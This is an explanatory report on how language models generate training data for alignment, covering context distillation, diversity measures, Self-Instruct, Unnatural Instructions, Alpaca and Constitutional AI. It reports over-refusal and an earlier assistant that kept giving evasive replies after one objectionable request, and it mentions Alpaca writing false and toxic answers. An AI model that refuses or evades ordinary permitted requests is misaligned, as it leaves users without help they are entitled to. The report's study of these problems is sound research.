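# Instruction-guided generation of training data for AI alignment and safety: methods, results and limits

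## How a written instruction becomes training data

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Picking a token, appending it and repeating the calculation generates text. The text that a user or developer supplies at the start is called the prompt. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, because a likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. A second phase, post-training, turns it into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of the practical work of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, happens during post-training and requires many examples.

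Language models now write many training examples. In instruction-guided generation, a developer describes the desired examples to a model in words, filters the output and trains on what remains. The model that writes the examples is called the generator, and the model that developers train or test with them is called the target model. The same model often serves as both.

### What the examples are for

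In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on prompts paired with good answers. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the answer more probable after its prompt.

Preference data instead consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can produce, such as tact. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a separate reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting version, because otherwise it can drift into odd text that happens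 to score high. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

### Why developers turned away from human-written data

The most obvious reason to use a model instead of human annotators is cost. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), generated data has succeeded in post-training because developers need large amounts of data for narrow purposes, where human annotation is expensive or slow.

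The other complaint about human-written data is its narrow range. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) observed that people who write instructions for models mostly reproduce the popular tasks in language-processing research and miss much of what users might ask. Writing a good example takes creativity to think of the task and expertise to solve it, and few annotators have much of both. Generators' advantage in cost is much more certain than any advantage in range.

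According to Lambert, generated answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference labels as a competitive asset. Lambert also cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while generated labels have little noise but more systematic bias. If that is right, the usual remedy of collecting more data helps less with generated labels, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset while systematic bias remains.

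### The pipeline

Most methods follow the same sequence of steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a loop in which a generator expands a small seed set and the output is then filtered and scored. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work into generation, curation and evaluation.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to withhold the home addresses of private people but still help with the addresses of shops and public offices. The developers start from this one-sentence requirement, while other projects start from a constitution (a list of principles or a longer document describing how a model should behave) or a detailed safety policy. They then write a few prompts by hand as seed examples, such as a request for a former partner's current address and a request for the address of the tax office in Leeds.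 The second kind matters as much as the first, because without it the training may produce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

The generator then writes more prompts, commonly by few-shot prompting. Each time, the developers' script puts a different handful of seeds in the generator's prompt, and the generator continues the pattern by writing another prompt. The script may also add some generated prompts to the pool, so that later ones build on them as well as on the seeds. Even so, a gap in the seeds can easily persist. If every seed concerns former partners and celebrities, a thousand generated prompts may include none about a witness in a trial.

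A model then answers each generated prompt, usually with the requirement in its context. Supervised fine-tuning needs one answer per prompt. For preference data, the model writes two or more answers, and a judge model (a model or classifier that scores or filters other models' output) selects the one that best fits the requirement.

Developers then filter the examples, using simple rules to remove texts that are too long or too short, answers that merely repeat the question, and near-copies of examples already in the set. A judge model can look for subtler faults, such as an answer that refuses politely and then gives the address anyway. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that scoring with language models introduces model-specific biases, and Lambert cites evidence that models favour their own writing. A model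 that filters its own output may therefore pass errors the filter is meant to catch. Developers train the target model on the remaining examples, test it, and often revise the requirement or the seeds and repeat the process.

Researchers used written instructions to generate training data before chat assistants made the practice common. In *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, Schick and Schütze (2021) gave GPT-2 XL instructions such as "Write two sentences that mean the same thing" and trained a much smaller model on the labelled pairs it generated. In a hand-checked sample, only 47% of the pairs that were supposed to have the same meaning actually did, yet on average the small model slightly outscored comparable models trained on human-labelled pairs.

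### Context distillation

An instruction in the prompt affects the model only while it is there. It also adds computing time to every request and takes up part of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Context distillation trains the instruction's effect into the model's parameters.

For example, a developer puts the address rule in a model's prompt, followed by a user's question: "My old flatmate has moved. Can you find her new address?" The model replies that it can't look up where a private person lives and suggests that a mutual friend pass on a message. The developer saves the question and the reply, deletes the rule, and fine-tunes the model to give that reply to the question alone. After training on enough such pairs, the model tends to answer as if the rule were still in its prompt.

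In symbols, let $c$ be the instruction, $x$ the question, $p_0$ the model before training and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The developer samples an answer

$$y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

and then adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

At the outset, the two lines differ only in $c$. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that ordinary distillation works because a stronger teacher trains a weaker student, whereas in context distillation the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts.

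Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their context was a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They did not train on sampled answers. They ran existing text through the model with and without the prompt and minimised the gap between the two sets of predictions,

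$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ the text, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, with zero for identical ones. Training on sampled answers pursues the same aim by a different route, since on average it minimises the same divergence over the answers the teacher would write.

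Context distillation trains a model to write what would come after the fourteen conversations, whereas fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would train it to write more text like them. The Anthropic researchers explained the difference with a counting example. A model whose prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list makes the model more likely to produce lists of numbers, but it doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

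Snell and colleagues measured how much of an instruction's effect a student model retains after training. The teacher model generated the practice inputs for ten language tasks. With a task description and four worked examples in its prompt, the teacher scored 43.4 out of 100 for word overlap. The student scored 9.0 before training because it received only the input, which did not identify the task. After training it scored 34.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap while using roughly an eleventh as many tokens as the teacher at the time of use.

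The remaining quarter suggests a limit. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) treats the prompted model's performance as the theoretical upper limit for the distilled model, and adds that the training may reduce the variety of the model's output. Snell and colleagues allow one exception, in which a distilled model that learns from several prompts at once can outperform each individual teacher. For safety data, the limit means that where the prompted model misreads the rule, the distilled model learns the misreading, and the rule is no longer in the prompt for anyone to inspect.

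*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) contrasts the ordinary method, in which the teacher writes the answers, with a newer "on-policy" variant. In this variant, the student writes answers from the prompt alone, and the teacher, which also sees the instruction, supplies the target probabilities for each token. This addresses a weakness of the ordinary method, which gives the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, even though an early mistake can lead to more when the model is used. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used the on-policy approach to train the contents of system prompts, a developer's standing instructions, into models. They report higher accuracy than the baseline methods and less damage to abilities outside the training tasks.

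### Measuring repetition

A set of 50,000 generated prompts may be only a few hundred prompts, each slightly reworded many times. Nobody can check for this by reading them all, so researchers use scores to measure the repetition.

ROUGE-L compares two texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has length $\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)$ and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then

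$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{m+n}.$$

Wang and colleagues added a new instruction to their dataset only if its similarity score against every instruction already there was below 0.7. The score is based on the longest subsequence of words that two instructions share. "Write a polite email refusing a request" and "Write a short email refusing a request" have seven words each and share a subsequence of six, so they score 6/7, or about 0.86. "Decline this request in a courteous message" also has seven words and means much the same as the first instruction, but their longest shared subsequence is one word, so they score 1/7, or about 0.14. If the dataset contained only the first instruction, the filter would reject the second and accept the third.

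Distinct-$n$ applies to a whole dataset. An $n$-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}.$$

A value near 1 means that almost nothing recurs. The measure comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), a study of early chatbots in which four stock replies, among them "I don't know", made up 32% of one system's output. The original version divided by the number of words, a small difference that can matter when comparing figures across papers. Applied to the email sentences, distinct-$n$ goes wrong in the same way as ROUGE-L:

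| Pair of sentences | ROUGE-L | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a polite email…" and "Write a short email…" | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "Write a polite email…" and "Decline this request…" | 0.14 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The second pair asks for nearly the same thing twice and gets a perfect score on distinct-2.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures roughly what share of a text's $n$-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each text $d$ in a dataset $D$ as the candidate, takes all the others as references, and averages:

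$$\text{Self-BLEU}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \text{BLEU}\big(d,\; D \setminus \{d\}\big).$$

A high value is bad here. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, so researchers tend to score only a sample of a large dataset.

All of these count words. Embedding distance tries to get at meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, such that texts with similar meanings receive vectors pointing in similar directions. For two texts with vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ the cosine distance is

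$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert},$$

and a dataset's score is usually the average over pairs. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) computes it this way over sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts, and *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) applies the same distance to collections of safety prompts for image generators. A good embedding model should place the polite email and the courteous message close together. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used Self-BLEU for form and embedding distance for meaning, since neither covers for the other.

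Embedding scores have problems too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared nine measures on human and machine summaries of news articles. BERTScore, the one built on embeddings, varied little, with every source on one news dataset scoring between 0.667 and 0.702, and it failed to separate human from machine writing. The paper also found a serious flaw in the word-counting measures. They give longer texts lower scores because longer texts reuse more words. On a relative of distinct-$n$ with a maximum of 4, full news articles scored 2.64, while the opening three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. Comparing these scores across datasets with different text lengths therefore means little. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by cutting every text to exactly 100 words before scoring, but this ignores everything after the cut.

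### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the examples in a dataset differ from one another. Coverage is how much of the range of situations that matter has at least one example. Diversity can be measured from the dataset alone, but measuring coverage also requires an outside account of what the dataset should contain. A thousand prompts asking for home addresses could vary in language, tone, length and excuse, score well on every measure above, and still include none from a debt collector. Hong and colleagues encountered this problem with red-teaming prompts, which are meant to draw harmful answers out of a model. Making the prompts more dissimilar raised coverage only a little, because a small set of very different prompts can still miss most of the situations that matter.

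One outside account that researchers use is a body of real data. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a measure of the share of real examples that have at least one generated example nearby. This works only if the real data is complete, and it seldom is for rare harms.

Another is a list of topics. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) measured both embedding diversity and coverage of a taxonomy (a branching list of subjects) on the same datasets. Real datasets were sometimes more and sometimes less diverse than generated ones by embedding distance, but they almost always covered less of the taxonomy. The taxonomies were the researchers' own, so the result depends on how well those lists describe the domain.

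*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a list of safety-related features, which are patterns of activity inside a model, and counts how many of them a dataset activates. Random generation of safety examples left a substantial part of the list uncovered, while generation aimed at the listed features covered 99.74% of it with the same budget. High coverage is expected when a method is scored on the same list it works from. The shortfall of random generation is still informative, because a simple pipeline generates examples in a similar way.

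### What counts as evidence

Zhang and colleagues divide evaluations of generated data into extrinsic ones, which measure the performance of a model trained on the data, and intrinsic ones, which examine the data itself. Most published evaluations are extrinsic. The two kinds can give opposite results. For example, the labels in Schick and Schütze's dataset would have looked poor on inspection, but a model trained on the dataset performed well.

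A training experiment can show whether the data changes a model's behaviour in the intended direction. Researchers need to measure the behaviour before and after training, and ideally compare the model with one trained on the same amount of other data. Such an experiment rarely shows which property of the data caused the change. Head-to-head comparisons are better for this, because researchers vary one part of the pipeline, such as the generator or the wording of the instruction, keep the rest fixed, and see which version gives better data or a better model.

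Inspecting a dataset, by reading samples or computing scores like those above, shows whether the examples are correct, varied and complete. It can reveal a missing subject that no benchmark tests, but not how much the gap will matter after training.

Researchers use some generated prompts only to test a finished target model, not to train one. They count the harmful or strange answers, which can establish that a failure exists and roughly how often these prompts trigger it. A low count is weaker evidence, since the model may be safe or the set of prompts may be narrow.

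Academic experiments usually can't test whether a method still works at full scale, in a product, alongside everything else in post-training. Developers' reports on their own models provide some evidence about this, but developers have often changed several things between one model and the next, and outsiders seldom have the data or earlier versions needed to separate the effects.

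## Training experiments with tasks a model wrote itself

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any text but seldom did what a user asked. OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, a series of models trained on human demonstrations and private user data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues tried a much cheaper method. They had GPT-3 write instructions and answers, starting from a small set of human examples, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the output. Because GPT-3 generated its own training data, the improvement could not have come from a stronger model.

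### The Self-Instruct algorithm

Each task consists of an instruction $I$ and one or more instances, and each instance pairs an input $X$ with a correct output $Y$. For the instruction "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input might be 10, 92, 2 and the output 2, 10, 92. Some instructions, such as a request for an essay on school safety, need no input. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks with one instance each. Twenty-five of these were classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of labels.

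A round of generation starts with a prompt that reads "Come up with a series of tasks" and lists eight instructions, numbered 1 to 8. Six are human-written seeds, and the other two, included for diversity, are ones GPT-3 generated in earlier rounds. The prompt ends with "Task 9:" and GPT-3 continues the list.

GPT-3 next labels each new instruction by whether it describes a classification task. The prompt contains 12 seed instructions that do and 19 that don't, followed by the new instruction.

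For a task that isn't classification, GPT-3 works input-first. It sees several complete tasks as a pattern, writes an input for the new instruction, and then writes the output. On classification tasks, this order produced lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. A model trained on such examples could simply learn to give that label every time. The researchers therefore reversed the order for classification. GPT-3 first lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. In symbols, input-first generation samples

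$$X \sim p(\cdot \mid I), \qquad Y \sim p(\cdot \mid I, X),$$

while output-first generation fixes a label $Y$ and samples

$$X \sim p(\cdot \mid I, Y).$$

Besides applying the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7, the script discards instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 handles only text. It also removes duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input. Instructions that pass join the pool for later rounds.

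Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for two passes over the data, training it to produce the output and not the instruction. They varied the layout of the training prompts, including a label such as "Task:" in only some of them, to keep the model from depending on one format.

The procedure resembles context distillation, because GPT-3 wrote its answers with worked examples in the prompt and had to answer without them after training. On this view, fine-tuning mostly made permanent an ability that GPT-3 already had when its prompt included examples.

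The run produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. Generation cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost another $338. In a hand check of 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part.

### How well the trained model followed instructions

Wang and colleagues first tested the model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language-processing tasks with written instructions. They used 100 examples of each task and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer.

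| Model | Data used to tune it | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | human-curated tasks from the T0 project | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's private human data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | training tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct data and those training tasks | 51.6 |

Some of the 33-point rise, from 6.8 to 39.9, probably came from GPT-3 learning to answer briefly and stop. Its starting score was unusually low. T5-LM, an untuned model with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7 on the same test. Before training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, and ROUGE-L heavily penalizes extra length. If the reference answer is one word and the model gives that word followed by 99 others, the score is $2 \times 1/(1+100)$, or about 2 out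 of 100, although the answer was right.

A better comparison is with GPT-3 fine-tuned on the T0 data. Both versions started from the same model, and the researchers limited the T0 set to about 50,000 examples to keep the amounts of data comparable. The version trained on generated data scored two points higher, although the T0 data had taken a great deal of human work. Training on the benchmark's own tasks worked much better than either, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shared style and format of the benchmark's training and test instructions. Adding the generated data to those tasks raised the score by another two points.

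Most tasks in the benchmark come from research and lean towards classification. Some of the researchers therefore wrote 252 new instructions closer to ordinary use, on topics such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of these researchers rated the models' answers on a four-level scale, from valid and satisfying to irrelevant or completely invalid. The Self-Instruct model's share of acceptable answers, meaning those in the top two levels, was 5 percentage points below InstructGPT-001's and well above those of the versions trained on the T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. OpenAI's newer InstructGPT-002 and 003 performed better still.

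The raters had helped write both the paper and the test instructions, so they had a stake in the result, but they did not know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The published figures come from one rater, though the other's ratings showed the same trends.

### More examples or better answers

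Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, the smallest containing only the 175 seeds. Ratings on the 252 instructions improved steadily as the data grew, but almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. The generated tasks therefore added something to the seeds. On Super-NaturalInstructions, performance levelled off after only a few hundred instructions. The researchers suggest that their data differs too much from typical research tasks to help further on that benchmark. Another possible reason is that a model can learn the form of a short answer from relatively few examples.

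Improving the answers had a larger effect. The researchers kept the generated instructions and inputs, had InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. The resulting model scored 10 percentage points higher in the human ratings than the one trained on GPT-3's own answers. GPT-3 had evidently generated usable tasks but answered many of them badly. However, the gain came from a model that OpenAI had already trained with human help, so it doesn't show GPT-3 improving itself.

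### Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca

Two other projects used a stronger generator from the start. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), developed in parallel with Self-Instruct, used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The project needed only 15 seed examples, in five sets of three. Each prompt showed one set, and the generator wrote a fourth example with an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer, such as "True or False". It wrote the answers in a separate step. The researchers sampled the tasks from almost the full range of likely tokens to get variety, but always took the most probable token for the answers to get accuracy. Generating tasks and answers in one step lowered the trained model's score by 1.7 points.

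They then had a model rephrase each instruction in freer language, which expanded 68,478 examples to 240,670. The target model was T5-LM, which they also trained on an equal amount of human-curated data from Super-NaturalInstructions with all other settings the same:

| Training data for T5-LM | Examples | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0 test tasks | BIG-bench Hard (original format) | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
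| none | 0 | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| human-curated | 64,000 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| generated | 64,000 | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| generated, with rephrasings | 240,670 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

Models trained on the generated data did better than those trained on the human-curated data on every test except the human-curated data's own benchmark, even though only 56.5% of 200 hand-checked generated examples were correct. Rephrasing helped most on the tests whose wording differed most from the seeds. Honovich and colleagues think their core examples kept the seeds' rigid format, and that models trained on them came to rely on it.

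The choice of seeds also affected scores. With 2,000 training examples generated from a single set of seeds, four of the five sets gave scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth gave 41.9. In the fifth set, only one of the three seeds stated a constraint on the answer, and 1,376 of the 2,000 generated examples had no constraint. The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Simply numbering the examples gave a score of 48.7, compared with 46.9 for adding an explicit command to write instructions for other tasks.

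Honovich and colleagues found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, from 250 up to 64,000, without a plateau. Such a trend can resemble Self-Instruct's levelling-off, because going from 32,000 examples to 64,000 improves performance no more than going from 250 to 500. The two projects also used different generators, target models and tests, any of which could explain the remaining difference. Generating more examples could still be worthwhile, at an estimated two cents each compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one.

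The following year, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) used the 175 Self-Instruct seeds to prompt a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and trained Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on the output. They also simplified the pipeline. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, they wrote a new prompt that spelled out the requirements for the instructions, asked for 20 instructions at a time, dropped the classification check, and kept one instance per instruction. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and the initial training run took three hours and cost less than $100.

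In blind comparisons on the Self-Instruct test instructions, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher, text-davinci-003, won 89 times. The five student authors judged the comparisons themselves and cautioned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. It also covered only single exchanges. Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were.

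### Distillation and self-improvement

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people now use "distillation" loosely to mean training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions are both examples. The OpenAI models that generated their data had been tuned using the work of people paid to demonstrate and judge good answers, and a second model trained on those outputs inherits some of the results. "Almost no human labour" therefore describes only the making of the new dataset, because the model that generated it depended on human work.

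An experiment by Honovich and colleagues shows how much depended on the tuned generator. They trained T5-LM on 2,000 examples at a time and changed which model wrote which part:

| Model that wrote the tasks | Model that wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| untuned GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| untuned GPT-3 | untuned GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Untuned GPT-3 was nearly as good at inventing tasks, but its answers made the training data much worse. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues gained 10 points by replacing GPT-3's answers.

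The 4.1 result seems to contradict Self-Instruct, where training on GPT-3's own answers worked. Different prompts probably explain the difference in results. In Self-Instruct, the prompt included complete tasks with their answers, and the script cut off the text as soon as GPT-3 began another task. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the new task followed by "Output:". They found that it often began with the correct answer and then ran on into repetition or tangents. An untuned model's own answers can therefore be used to train it to follow instructions if developers supply the missing structure through worked examples and a stopping rule. This is self-improvement only in a narrow sense, since it makes existing abilities easier to use and gives no evidence of new ones.

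### Generated instructions in current training

These datasets are small by current standards. Lambert notes that Alpaca contained about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for reasoning models, has about 10 billion. Generating new prompts from seed examples is now a routine part of post-training, often with a stronger teacher model. For example, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction data whose custom part combines human-written prompts with instructions generated by stronger models.

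Models also write tasks for reinforcement learning, where a program can often check the result and no teacher has to supply the answer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such tasks must be solvable, diverse and matched to the model's current ability. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), an agent that practised only on generated tasks scored 59.67 on AppWorld, a test of multi-step work in simulated apps, compared with 62.65 for one trained on human-written tasks. Such training is closer to self-improvement than Self-Instruct was, because the environment can provide feedback when the model fails.

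### Rare tasks, bias and safety

Wang and colleagues expected their method to help mostly with common kinds of task, because language models do best on what is common in their training text. They warned that the trained model might be brittle on unusual or creative instructions. Neither of their tests separated common tasks from rare ones, so the difference in gains remained unknown. They also suspected that the method works best with large models, which would exclude groups with little computing power.

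The researchers also worried that the loop might amplify social biases, such as stereotypes about race and gender. GPT-3's output goes back into its prompts and then into its training, so a bias in early examples can recur in later ones. The researchers had already seen a mild form of this in the unbalanced classification labels, which they traced to the model's prior biases. They fixed the labels by reversing the order of generation, but stereotypes have no equally simple fix. Keeping six human-written examples in every prompt may limit the amplification, though they did not measure this.

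Lambert regards the related fear of "model collapse" as largely outdated. In model collapse, repeated training on a model's own output steadily narrows what it can produce. This mostly happens when developers train on unfiltered text from a single model, and they can avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, and removing duplicates and poor examples. Self-Instruct used one model and fairly weak filters, but it trained only once, so it offers little evidence either way. Removing duplicates also would not correct a stereotype that appears in many different wordings.

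Self-Instruct is subtitled "Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions", but it tested alignment only as the ability to follow instructions. Neither evaluation measured whether the model refused dangerous requests, avoided abuse or protected private information, although a model that learns only to comply could become more dangerous as well as more useful. The human raters judged whether an answer accurately and effectively completed the task, so a well-judged refusal would probably count as a failure. One of the seeds, "Return the SSN number for the person", is a request for someone's US Social Security number. It may have been a harmless exercise in finding a number in a supplied text, but no step in the pipeline separated instructions that a model should follow from those it should decline.

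Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca gave false, toxic and stereotyped answers, and showed that it could write convincing misinformation. They restricted the model to academic research partly because "we have not designed adequate safety measures". They put a content filter on the public demo but later took the demo offline, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies.

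## Training experiments with answers written under a list of principles

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 add a short list of written principles to the data generation pipeline, partly to teach the model which requests to decline. In Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, a model answers first and then revises its answer to fit a principle. In Self-Align, from Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a model works out which principles apply before it answers.

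In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without using any human labels about harm. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could go on giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers (paid online annotators) who labelled its answers had rewarded evasion.

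### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it readily complies with harmful requests. In the paper's main example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a fictitious app. A script then adds a request to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next, the script adds a request to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model produces one that advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The training example consists of the user's question and this last answer. It leaves out the first answer, the critique and the principle, much as context distillation leaves out the instruction.

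Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each consisting of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. Many deal with harm in general terms and resemble one another, while others target sexism, crime or unsuitability for children, and one concerns what a thoughtful friend or therapist would say. The model revises each answer four times in a row, using a principle drawn at random each time. It sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the prompt also includes a few worked examples.

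In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the model wrote in its second critique that this answer was perfect. In its fourth critique, it wrote that the discussion of illegality was too intense for young children. The fourth revision omits that discussion, which probably makes the answer slightly worse for adults. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later revisions changed little.

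They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, one with no assistant training, on the revisions from all four steps. To preserve as much helpfulness as possible, they mixed in the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary questions, two per question.

### Preference labels from a model

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A judge model, usually a plain pretrained one, receives the conversation, both answers and a principle, and must complete the sentence "The answer is:" with A or B. The principle is again drawn at random, from a separate set of 16 for this stage. Under one of them, the judge picks the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

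The script records how probable the judge model considers each letter and turns the two probabilities into a target

$$t = \frac{p(\mathrm{A})}{p(\mathrm{A}) + p(\mathrm{B})}.$$

A preference model, which is Anthropic's term for a reward model, then learns to give the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ that match the target. In the standard form of this training, it minimises

$$-t \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-t)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A),$$

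where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, so a confident judge model produces a large gap in scores and a hesitant one a small gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded targets than from rounding each one to 0 or 1.

They also tried having the judge model reason step by step before choosing. This made it more accurate on test questions, but after reasoning it usually strongly favored one answer, so the targets were close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these targets gave more extreme responses. To fix this, the researchers forced every target into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. In the formula above, a target of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6, while a target of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4.

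The preference model also learned from human comparisons, but only ones about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the first-stage model to write answers that score well. The whole procedure used the following data:

| Data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming prompts, both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts, both stages | 135,296 | none |
| Revised answers (four per red-teaming prompt) | none | 731,324 |
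| Harmlessness comparisons | none | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | none |
| Extra red-teaming prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 491,142 |
| Extra helpfulness prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 474,300 |

The generated red-teaming prompts came from few-shot prompting of a pretrained model, which did not use the principles. The principles affect only the answers and the labels, so if the prompts leave out a kind of harm, a new principle about it will add few examples of it to the training data.

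### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered every message, and picked the better answer each time. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of their models. They converted the comparisons to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful.

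After the first stage alone, the model was more harmless than the helpful-only assistant but less so than the earlier assistant trained on human harm labels, and it was less helpful than both. After reinforcement learning, the models scored significantly higher on harmlessness than all the others, and at any given level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the models trained on human labels. Having the judge model reason step by step made the trained models slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

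The comparison with the earlier assistant was uneven, though. In these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The crowdworkers whose labels had trained the earlier assistant had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably favoured evasion. They say the new instruction probably lowered that assistant's harmlessness score. The test therefore shows that Constitutional AI better met the new standard, but not that labels from a model are better than human labels collected under the same standard.

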